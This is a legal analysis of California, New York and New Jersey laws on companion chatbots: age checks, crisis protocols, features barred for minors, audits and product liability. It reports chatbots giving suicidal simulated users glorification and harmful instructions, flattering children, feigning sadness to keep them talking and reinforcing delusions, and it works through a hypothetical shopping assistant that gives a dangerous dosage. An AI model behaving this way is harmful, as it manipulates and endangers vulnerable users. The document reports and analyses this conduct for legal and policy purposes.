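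People who open a chatbot in a web browser may produce no such signal. For them, the operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed regulations on this in May 2026 and is due to finish them by the end of the year. The proposal, as Eichen and Leong describe it, permits facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. It rejects age limits in the terms of service and self-declaration, so a button like textwith-me's would not be enough.

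An operator can instead skip the age check and apply children's protections to everybody. Users would not have to show an ID or their face, but adults would get a chatbot with no lasting memory and a two-hour daily limit. The operator could not change those default settings for a user without actual knowledge that the user was not a child. It would also have to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in any user. A company that offers a homework helper might choose this option, but one that sells virtual partners could hardly do so.

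Anthropic and Matchwell already restrict their services to adults, and Inflection AI describes Pi as suitable only for adults. Adam's Law would require an age check to enforce such a policy.

The age rule has no delayed start date. It gives operators the alternative of treating every user as a child, but the child protections they would then apply do not begin until July 1, 2027. Read literally, the law gives operators that choose this alternative no protections to apply for the first six months.

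### Risk assessment, mitigation and safeguards

From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows children must document a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
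- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must summarize its test results and describe its methods, including the public benchmarks it consulted and any child-safety experts who helped design new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no tests of its own. It can cover comparable chatbots in a single assessment, or reuse a substantially similar one it prepared under another law.

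The operator must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" every child safety risk it identified. The weakness is that an operator that looks less hard will find fewer risks to mitigate. The law also doesn't set a level of remaining risk at which the operator must withhold the chatbot. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator changes it substantially. Any update that materially changes its performance counts as a substantial change, and AI companies make such updates often.

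Other safeguards apply to every companion chatbot that children can use, whatever the assessment finds. By default, the operator must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of its companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Users aged 16 and 17 can still return to stored conversations, as long as the operator does not use them to build lasting profiles. The time limits would probably also apply to a 16-year-old using a general assistant with memory for a long school project.

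The crisis rules are stricter than SB 243's. If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

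Adam's Law also lists 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include encouraging self-harm and taking part in obscene material, where the restriction now covers more than images. They also include claiming to be sentient, flattering a child excessively, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support and suggesting that the child needs to come back often. Several of these behaviors are close to what a companion app sells, so an operator may find it simpler to exclude children than to redesign the product.

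### The independent audit

An operator that allows children must have an outside auditor check whether it has policies that comply with Adam's Law and whether it follows them. For chatbots already available, the first audit is due by January 1, 2029. A chatbot released after that date needs an audit before its release. Audits then recur every two years. The operator also needs an additional audit before releasing a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children.

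The public will see only a high-level summary, which the operator must post within 90 days of receiving the auditor's report. The attorney general gets a fuller summary within 30 business days and can demand the report itself "for cause", but must keep it confidential.

Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, the second of which applies if another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, so the second version will probably apply. That version omits some detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 covers them. It also omits a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

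Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. This saves startups a considerable expense, but it probably also exempts most specialist companion apps, which performed worst in the only test described below that included them.

### Compliance in SB 243's first year

Operators must publish their crisis protocols. This is the easiest duty to check from outside, and at least some operators have complied. Inflection AI posted its protocol ten days before the law took effect and cites the statute. Anthropic's protocol doesn't mention SB 243, but it includes a notice that the service "may not be suitable for some individuals, including minors", which closely follows the statutory warning. Anthropic may regard Claude as covered by the law, or it may have included the notice as a precaution.

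Before the law took effect, Ryan Brewster and colleagues found that only 46.7 percent of companion platforms had content policies on self-harm, compared with all of the general assistants they studied, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*. No one appears to have repeated the count since. Character.AI, a large companion platform, closed its companions to users under 18 in November 2025, after Newsom signed SB 243, but the health department did not attribute the decision to the law in its announcement.

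Published policies are only indirect evidence of how chatbots behave. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. The chatbots referred the user to outside help, as SB 243 requires, in every conversation, and they did so in the first reply in 99.7 percent of them.

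The simulated user then refused help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer model stopped sooner. But persistence in recommending help did not always come with attention to the user's safety. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of replies, whereas the Claude models had asked in nearly every reply to a refusal. SB 243 does not distinguish between these responses. The researchers tested the models through a developer interface, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add, so the results are better evidence about the models than about the products California regulates.

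In mid-2026, Liao, Lim and colleagues ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with companion apps and general assistants for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). One AI played users in a suicidal crisis, and a second AI flagged harmful behavior in the replies. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged between 12.0 and 17.4 flags per conversation, depending on the app and the character. Among the general assistants, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 and Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0. When the simulated user was planning suicide, the companion apps' replies included glorification and harmful instructions.

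This is worrying, but it doesn't establish a violation of SB 243. The simulated users were Singaporean, and an operator may use different safeguards in California. The AI judge came from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5.5, and the human experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior but did not check the judge's labels. SB 243 requires an operator to maintain a protocol but sets no success rate for it. If the apps behave the same way with Californians, a plaintiff could argue that a protocol that fails this often is not one "for preventing" such content.

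No court seems to have heard that argument yet. Private suits have been possible since January 1, as National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) noted that month, but neither the press nor the law firms that follow SB 243 appear to have reported a suit or state action under it.

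## What New York requires of AI companion operators

Article 47 requires anyone who offers an AI companion in New York to have a protocol for users in crisis and to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Both requirements protect adults as well as children. S9051B, which leaves Article 47 in force, protects only users under 18 but is much stricter. Starting January 1, 2027, it bars twelve kinds of chatbot feature.

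### The crisis protocol

Section 1701 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) makes it unlawful to operate or provide an AI companion unless it contains a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. When the companion detects either, it must show the user a notification with a referral to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline or a crisis text line. An operator that offers a companion without this protocol violates the law even if no user has ever mentioned suicide.

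California's SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing suicide-related content, whereas New York's law requires one for responding to what the user has written. A chatbot that shows a hotline number and then continues a sympathetic conversation, as Claude does, fits New York's wording better. But New York's section 1701 doesn't expressly prohibit a chatbot from encouraging suicide. A chatbot that gave the number and then encouraged the user to attempt suicide would presumably fail the "reasonable efforts" test, though a court would have to read that into the text.

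Davis Polk points out that the law leaves unclear what makes a protocol "reasonable" and what counts as an "expression" of self-harm. The statute defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", so a user who has no wish to die can still trigger the referral. It is less clear whether a teenager who asks how to cover old scars would trigger it.

Morrison Foerster notes that New York operators do not have to report anything to the state. Neither section 1701 nor section 1702 requires them to publish their protocols. Compliance is therefore harder for outsiders to check than in California, unless an operator serves both states and publishes one protocol for both.

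### The notice that the user is not talking to a human

Section 1702 (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) requires operators to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice at the beginning of any interaction with an AI companion and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Operators can give notice in speech or in writing, and the section doesn't specify wording or type size.

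Unlike California's SB 243, New York's law requires the notice even when nobody would mistake the chatbot for a human, such as when it looks like a cartoon robot. It also requires a reminder every three hours for all users, while SB 243 requires one only for users known to be minors.

The reminder does not have to suggest a break, and a user can read it and continue for another three hours. Governor Hochul's announcement of the law, reposted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, headed this duty "Interrupt extended use", which overstates what the statute requires.

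The legislature enacted these duties as part of the 2025–26 state budget, drawing on bills by Senator Kristen Gonzalez. Her statement at the time, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025), described the users of companion chatbots as often "vulnerable people of all ages". According to Pluribus News, the budget left out the bills' requirement for parental permission and liability for chatbots that promote self-harm. As a result, New York had no special protections for minors. Tobey and colleagues compared twelve state companion laws in September 2026 and found that only Rhode Island's also lacked them.

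### Guidance and enforcement under Article 47

State officials have given little guidance on the law. When it took effect, Hochul sent AI companies an open letter and Attorney General Letitia James warned that she would enforce it, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Six months later, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo by The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, stated that the attorney general had neither enforced Article 47 nor issued rules under it. Consistent with that, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described Kentucky's suit against the company behind Character.AI that same week as the first state action against an AI chatbot. No case under Article 47 appears to have become public since.

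James has also pursued chatbot companies in two ways that do not appear to rest on Article 47. In December 2025, she and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urging them to adopt safeguards for children and vulnerable people, according to MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025). In October 2026, she joined a coalition asking a bankruptcy court to attach child-safety and privacy conditions to any sale of Character.AI. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the attorneys general fear a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings.

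The lack of cases does not show whether operators comply. The duties cost little to meet, but an operator that ignores them can argue that its product lacks one of the three features that define an AI companion.

### The twelve features barred for minors

S9051B, whose text is in New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Eight of them make a chatbot seem like a person or a friend:

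- suggesting that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
- stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- presenting output as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal, even if the user asked for it;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- raising the user's emotions, in questions or otherwise, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
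- using health, well-being or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
- deceiving minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature;
- any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general identifies it by regulation.

The other four concern harmful outputs:

- endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful drug or alcohol use, or drug or alcohol abuse;
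- encouraging the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults;
- putting user engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails;
- producing, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Hardly anyone defends the harmful outputs. The relationship features are harder to judge because many of them are also part of ordinary conversation. If a child asks a chatbot for its favorite planet and it answers "I love Saturn," the law covers that answer as a personal opinion, even though the child asked for it. The law also seems to cover a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a student's history project, because the character is human, even though the student knows the chatbot is software.

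The rule on flattery became stricter as the bill moved through the legislature. The January draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), covered only outputs that prioritized flattery over the user's safety, but the final text dropped that condition. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy: a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be giving encouragement or prohibited flattery.

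The test for deception is also strict. A chatbot is "deceptive as to minors" if its outputs tend to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones.

### Memory and users in crisis

At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The statute restricts the use of such information but does not forbid storing it. It also does not define "session", so an operator cannot be sure whether a child who closes the app for ten minutes has started a new one.

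The memory rule has no exception for safety. In another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier disclosure to warn the child. The same problem arises if a teenager discloses suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are safe to take. The chatbot should handle the question cautiously anyway, but it may not be allowed to take Monday's disclosure into account. Adam's Law lets a parent turn the chatbot's memory back on, but New York does not.

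The rule on emotional questions could also keep a chatbot from checking on a suicidal user. If a suicidal teenager changes the subject, a chatbot that later asks whether they are safe arguably goes beyond a direct response. An attorney general would be unlikely to sue over that question, but a cautious company might train its chatbot not to ask it.

S9051B contains no duty to refer users to a crisis service and leaves that to Article 47. Under Article 47, a system is an AI companion only if, among other things, it asks unprompted emotional questions, which S9051B bars for minors. An operator that removes those questions for everyone may therefore no longer have an AI companion, and Article 47 would then not require it to refer a suicidal teenager to a hotline. If the operator keeps the questions for adults, the system is still an AI companion and the crisis protocol must cover all its users.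 The legislature could fix this by adding a referral duty to S9051B.

### Whether one bad answer is a violation

S9051B applies to design features that produce the listed behavior "at any point" during an interaction. It does not require a pattern, and it has no defense for operators that took reasonable measures. California's Adam's Law generally requires operators to take reasonable measures against harmful behavior. The difference matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and no operator can test every possible answer.

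The law firm Fox Rothschild wrote that New York was set to become the first state to prohibit certain companion features for minors outright. Connecticut's law comes close. It forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions, whereas New York's law does not depend on foreseeability.

The law defines an unsafe feature as a "design feature" that generates certain outputs, so an operator could argue that a single strange sentence from a chatbot trained to avoid such outputs is not a feature of its design. This reading seems reasonable for a stray compliment, but it would be less persuasive if the chatbot had helped a child plan self-harm.

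### How operators must determine age

An operator may provide the twelve features to a user only under two conditions. The user must not be a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows is under 18, and the operator must have used a permitted method to determine this. A user of unknown age meets the first condition but not the second, so the operator must withhold the features. An operator that withholds them from everyone does not need to check ages.

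The age-check requirement is compatible with the "actual knowledge" standard, although the Business Council objected that the two contradicted each other. If a face scan wrongly classifies a 16-year-old as an adult, the operator has not violated the law, because it used a permitted method and does not know the user's real age. The knowledge standard does not protect operators that never check users' ages.

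The wording still leaves a possible loophole, because an operator whose check was inconclusive could claim to have determined that the user is not someone it knows to be a minor. But a court would probably expect a finding that the user is an adult, since section 1804 refers to a determination of the user's "minor or adult status".

The permitted methods are those allowed under the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media features for minors, and under any further rules the attorney general issues. Where the rules are not yet in effect, S9051B sets its own requirements:

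- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep the retention of data to a minimum.
- The operator may accept a user's own statement of being under 18, but not a user's own statement of being an adult.
- The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator.

Under the last requirement, a company could still offer two methods that both require a government ID. The requirement can also be met by a method that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, so an outside firm could examine a driver's license and tell the operator only that the user is over 18. The attorney general could close this gap by regulation. LaCasse describes the requirement as a guarantee that one method will not rely on a government ID, and so did the sponsor, according to a Citizen Portal summary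 of the Assembly debate.

The operator must delete the information it collected for an age check immediately after the attempt, successful or not, unless state or federal law requires keeping it. It may not use the information for anything else. The operator can presumably keep the result, because otherwise it would have to check an adult again at every visit. But without the deleted information, it may later have trouble proving that a particular check was sound.

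### The case for S9051B and the objections to it

Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, which Gonzalez developed with James and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*). They mainly argue that some chatbots exploit children's attachment to them. The sponsor's memo, which Brinsa summarizes, describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, so that guilt keeps the users talking. The bill goes beyond dangerous content because a chatbot can do this without mentioning self-harm or sex.

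Supporters also point to how many teenagers use the products. A Common Sense Media survey found that 72 percent of those aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly, according to Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. These figures show how many teenagers the law could affect, but they don't measure harm, so they can't show how many it would help. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for regulation of large technology companies, reported that more than 300 of the state's mental health practitioners and over 20 organizations endorsed the bill. The Assembly passed it unanimously.

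Business groups objected most strongly to the bill's scope. The Business Council warned that it would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argued that companies might have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) defended covering general-purpose chatbots. A RAND study that Yanes cites may be the best evidence for that position. In it, 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 reported using chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A law limited to companion apps would not cover many of those conversations.

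S9051B restricts features rather than access, so calling it a "ban" is an exaggeration. A 15-year-old can still use an assistant that explains algebra, as long as it does not flatter her or recall that she said last week that tests make her anxious. But the objection about tutoring has some merit, because a chatbot that introduces itself as "your math tutor" seems to imply a professional relationship, and it is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else. Companies can change the wording to avoid this, but some may decide that excluding minors is cheaper.

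The legislature responded to one complaint. The January draft would have barred chatbots from referring to themselves as "I", "my" or "me". The Business Council's memo criticized this rule, and the final text omits it.

Vagueness remains a problem. The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained of unclear terms in June (CCIA, 2026). After the signing, Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told reporters it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The attorney general could clarify the terms by regulation, but the law does not require her to, and companies must comply from January 1 either way.

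The Business Council also wanted the state to give Article 47 time to work. This is a weak argument against S9051B, because Article 47 requires only notices and crisis referrals. An operator could comply fully and still let its chatbot tell a 13-year-old that it loves her and gets lonely when she logs off.

CCIA proposed protecting only children under 13. That would make compliance easier, since a chatbot for teenagers could keep its personality and memory. It would also exclude nearly everyone the supporters had in mind, including a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Hochul shared a letter from his mother at the signing.

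## Liability for injuries caused by a chatbot

Of the five measures, only A5607 would make a company pay for an injury even if it had been careful and had followed every other rule on chatbots. The short clause that would do this uses the language of product liability law and leaves open whether an injured user would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective.

### The liability clause

The official statement that Pizarro reprints and Giella's account of the bill both closely follow section 7 of the January template, so New Jersey seems to have copied this part. As Winters and colleagues wrote it, the section does four things:

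- It gives a provider a duty to ensure that the use of its chatbot does not cause injury.
- It makes the provider liable for "any injury it caused a user" through the use of the chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care.
- It makes the provider liable even if it neither distributed the chatbot directly to the user nor had a contract with them.
- It declares chatbots to be products for the purposes of product liability actions.

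A5607's duty to ensure that no injury happens is much stricter than a duty of reasonable care. A developer that spent a year testing its chatbot with outside doctors and still missed one dangerous answer would probably have met the duty of reasonable care, but not the duty in A5607.

The provision on contracts restates the rule, now standard for goods, that an injured person can sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it. Courts once let people sue only the business that had sold them the product. New Jersey's Supreme Court helped end that in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), which let a woman sue the maker of a car her husband had bought from a dealer. The rule matters for chatbots because many people use one company's model through another company's app and have no account with the model's developer. The template does not mention terms of service that disclaim liability,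 but the court in *Henningsen* refused to enforce a disclaimer against an injured person.

The duty in A5607 covers only users, which leaves out some victims. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself. If the mother never used the chatbot, her family could not rely on that duty. They could still benefit from the declaration that chatbots are products, because product liability law generally protects bystanders too.

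The template doesn't define "injury" either. In its testimony for the bill, EPIC listed financial scams and damaged reputations among the harms of chatbots, and "any injury" is broad enough to include them. New Jersey's existing product law is narrower, covering physical injury, emotional harm and damage to other property, but not purely financial loss, such as money a user loses by following a chatbot's investment tip.

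### What the New Jersey Product Liability Act requires

New Jersey's Product Liability Act of 1987 applies to nearly every claim for harm from a product, "irrespective of the theory underlying the claim". A plaintiff therefore usually can't avoid its limits by pleading negligence instead. The plaintiff has to prove that the product was not "reasonably fit, suitable or safe for its intended purpose" because of one of three kinds of defect:

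- a manufacturing defect, meaning that the item departed from its maker's specifications or performance standards, or from otherwise identical items;
- a warning defect, meaning that it lacked the warnings or instructions that a reasonably prudent person would have provided;
- a design defect, meaning that the product was unsafe even when made as intended.

Manufacturing defect claims fit chatbots poorly because users of the same version generally get the same software. A plaintiff might argue that a dangerous answer was a manufacturing defect because it departed from the developer's published rules for the chatbot, but most cases would probably be about warnings or design. In a design case, New Jersey courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and normally expect the plaintiff to show that a safer design was practical. Although this is called strict liability, the test is close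 to asking whether the company designed the product carefully.

The act also gives manufacturers three defenses in design cases. A manufacturer is not liable if no practical and technically feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. It is generally not liable for an inherent danger that ordinary users would recognize, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. It is also not liable for an unavoidably unsafe feature that came with an adequate warning.

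Chatbot companies could argue that no one knows how to build a language model that never makes mistakes, that ordinary users now know chatbots make them, and that a notice under the text box warns users. The first argument, about alternative designs, would be weaker if the plaintiff could point to a competing chatbot, or a later version of the same one, that handles the same question safely.

Under a 1995 law, a seller that did not make the product can usually get out of a strict liability claim by filing an affidavit that correctly identifies the manufacturer. The seller remains liable if it significantly controlled the defective part of the design or labeling, knew or should have known of the defect, or created it. It also remains liable if the manufacturer has no presence in the United States or cannot pay, which could matter for chatbots from small or foreign developers.

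The plaintiff must also prove that the product caused the harm, and A5607 would not change that. Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide. In response to the suit by Adam Raine's family, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed the 16-year-old to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

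New Jersey treats a plaintiff's own fault more leniently in product cases than in negligence cases. In a negligence case, the plaintiff's carelessness reduces the damages, and a plaintiff who was more at fault than the defendants gets nothing. In a product case outside the workplace, the plaintiff's conduct generally counts only if the plaintiff knew of the danger and unreasonably went ahead.

### Whether an injured user would still have to prove a defect

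Whether a provider would have to pay for an injury when its chatbot was not defective depends on how A5607 interacts with the Product Liability Act. For example, a chatbot might correctly repeat the dose printed on a bottle of ibuprofen, and a user who takes that dose might have an allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted. The chatbot would not be defective, but it would arguably have contributed to the injury.

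The argument that plaintiffs must still prove a defect starts with the provision that chatbots are products for the purposes of product liability actions. In New Jersey, the Product Liability Act governs those actions and makes manufacturers and sellers liable "only if" the plaintiff proves a defect. The template's provisions on reasonable care and contracts are compatible with that requirement because they closely follow section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of American injury law. Section 402A held sellers liable even if they had taken all possible care and had no contract with the injured person, but only for products in a defective condition. A judge who recognized the wording might well conclude that the drafters meant ordinary product liability.

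Section 6 of the template also preserves any "defense available at law or in equity". The three design defenses would be almost pointless if a plaintiff could win without showing a flaw in the design. A5607 may not include section 6, since the official statement does not mention it. But Danielsen told the committee that the bill makes a chatbot a product "under the liability framework", which suggests that he expected the existing framework to apply.

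Section 7 can be read as not requiring a defect, because the drafters borrowed from section 402A but left out its defect requirement, making the provider liable for "any injury it caused." Courts also try to give every provision of a statute some effect. Once chatbots are products, the Product Liability Act already lets an injured person sue a careful manufacturer without having a contract with it, so the liability provision would add very little if it also required a defect. If two statutes conflict, courts often apply the newer and more specific one.

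The clause is clearer in Illinois bill HB5044, which treats chatbots as products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions", which require a defect.

The template's wording alone slightly favors the argument that a product need not be defective for its provider to be liable. A New Jersey court would probably still require a defect, because liability for every injury from a product would be too drastic a change for legislators to make without saying so clearly. But a provider could not count on that ruling. The sponsors could settle the question by adding the word "defective" or by stating that the Product Liability Act does not apply.

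A5607 also conflicts with the rule for innocent sellers. The bill would cover businesses that only distribute a chatbot, while existing law lets many of them get out of a lawsuit by filing an affidavit that names the manufacturer. If A5607 preserves existing defenses, this procedure probably survives. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, predicts that bills such as HB5044 will limit both this defense and the argument that a product is really a service.

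### How courts have ruled on chatbots as products

Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. They have been even more reluctant when the harm came from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the ideas and expression in the book were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to do what its designers intended.

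The closest ruling under New Jersey law also went against the plaintiff. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk assessment that New Jersey courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. She alleged that it had contributed to the release of a man who then killed her son. The federal appeals court for the region held that the assessment was not a product, partly because information, guidance and recommendations are not products. A chatbot company would cite the ruling, although it is not binding precedent and a formula that scores defendants is quite unlike a chatbot.

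*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major ruling the other way. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI shortly after turning 14 and later died by suicide. The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her case, but Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed, including the product liability claims. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

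An app's design is hard to separate from what its chatbot writes. A failure to check users' ages is plainly a design defect. If a chatbot tells a teenager that it loves him, the sentence is an expression, but the company may have designed the chatbot to produce such sentences. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could cover much of what a chatbot writes, even though her ruling excludes ideas and expressions.

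She also let claims proceed against Google as the maker of a component part, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. Developers that supply models to other companies may therefore face product liability claims.

The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the case or an appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

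The prominent orders of 2026 were procedural. In February, the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to The National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing its "sycophantic design". The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) took the order as a sign that isolated complaints had become large-scale product litigation. Coordination makes the cases more important, but courts coordinate cases because they raise similar questions, without first deciding those questions.

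In April, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause the federal suit over the man who killed his mother. He ruled that the related state cases would not resolve every claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and no appeals court appears to have decided that question for any chatbot. A5607 would settle it in New Jersey, where litigation might otherwise take years to do so.

### What injured people can already claim in California and New York

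SB 243, Adam's Law, Article 47 and S9051B do not declare chatbots to be products or create strict liability for injuries. People injured by a chatbot can still sue under ordinary tort law, which governs compensation for harm, and many have. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint that the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson PC prepared for the San Francisco court, includes three negligence claims and two strict liability claims, one for defective design and one for failure to warn.

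California law favors plaintiffs once they establish that a chatbot is a product. A design is defective there if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Raine's family makes this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Alternatively, a plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. New Jersey law does not shift the burden of proof to the company in this way.

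Two recent statutes also help injured Californians indirectly. Under AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. SB 243 can help a plaintiff prove negligence, because California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a safety statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. If a companion app had no crisis protocol and a user then died by suicide, the family could use that presumption in a negligence claim and also sue under SB 243 itself.

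New York also allows claims for negligence and strict product liability. In a design case, the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible, much as in New Jersey. A plaintiff could cite a violation of Article 47 as evidence of negligence, although the company would respond that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

New York legislators have proposed going further. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*, Senate Bill S7263 would let users sue a company that deploys a chatbot if the chatbot harms them by giving advice that only a licensed professional may give. Mondaq's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* notes that the company would have to disclose that users are talking to an AI, but could not escape liability by doing so. The bill reached the Senate floor in March 2026 and does not appear to have become law. A separate Senate bill would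 add a section on "liability for chatbot responses" to the General Business Law.

### A wrong dosage from a retailer's chatbot

Suppose an online retailer sells painkillers and has a shopping assistant on its website. The assistant runs on another company's model, and the retailer wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the product catalog. An adult customer in Trenton asks how often she can take the 500-milligram acetaminophen tablets she has bought. The assistant tells her to take two every two hours. The label specifies two every six hours and no more than six a day. She follows the assistant's advice for two days without reading the label and suffers liver damage, with losses of $200,000.

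Under present New Jersey law, her lawyer would first have to decide whether to call the assistant a product. *Rodgers* suggests that it isn't one, because a dosage is guidance. In that case, she would sue for negligence and try to show that the retailer never tested the assistant on medical questions, or knew of similar errors and left it running. The retailer would have difficulty arguing that it isn't responsible for what its assistant says. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024, when Air Canada made it about what its website's chatbot had told a passenger about discounted fares.

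The developer would be harder to sue for negligence because it never dealt with the customer and could cite any instructions it had given the retailer about medical questions.

She might do better if the court treated the assistant as a product. She could argue that the design was defective because the assistant generated its own dosage when it could have quoted the label in the catalog. The retailer could not easily use the innocent seller rule, because it wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the catalog. The developer would argue that it supplied a sound component and that the retailer assembled the product badly.

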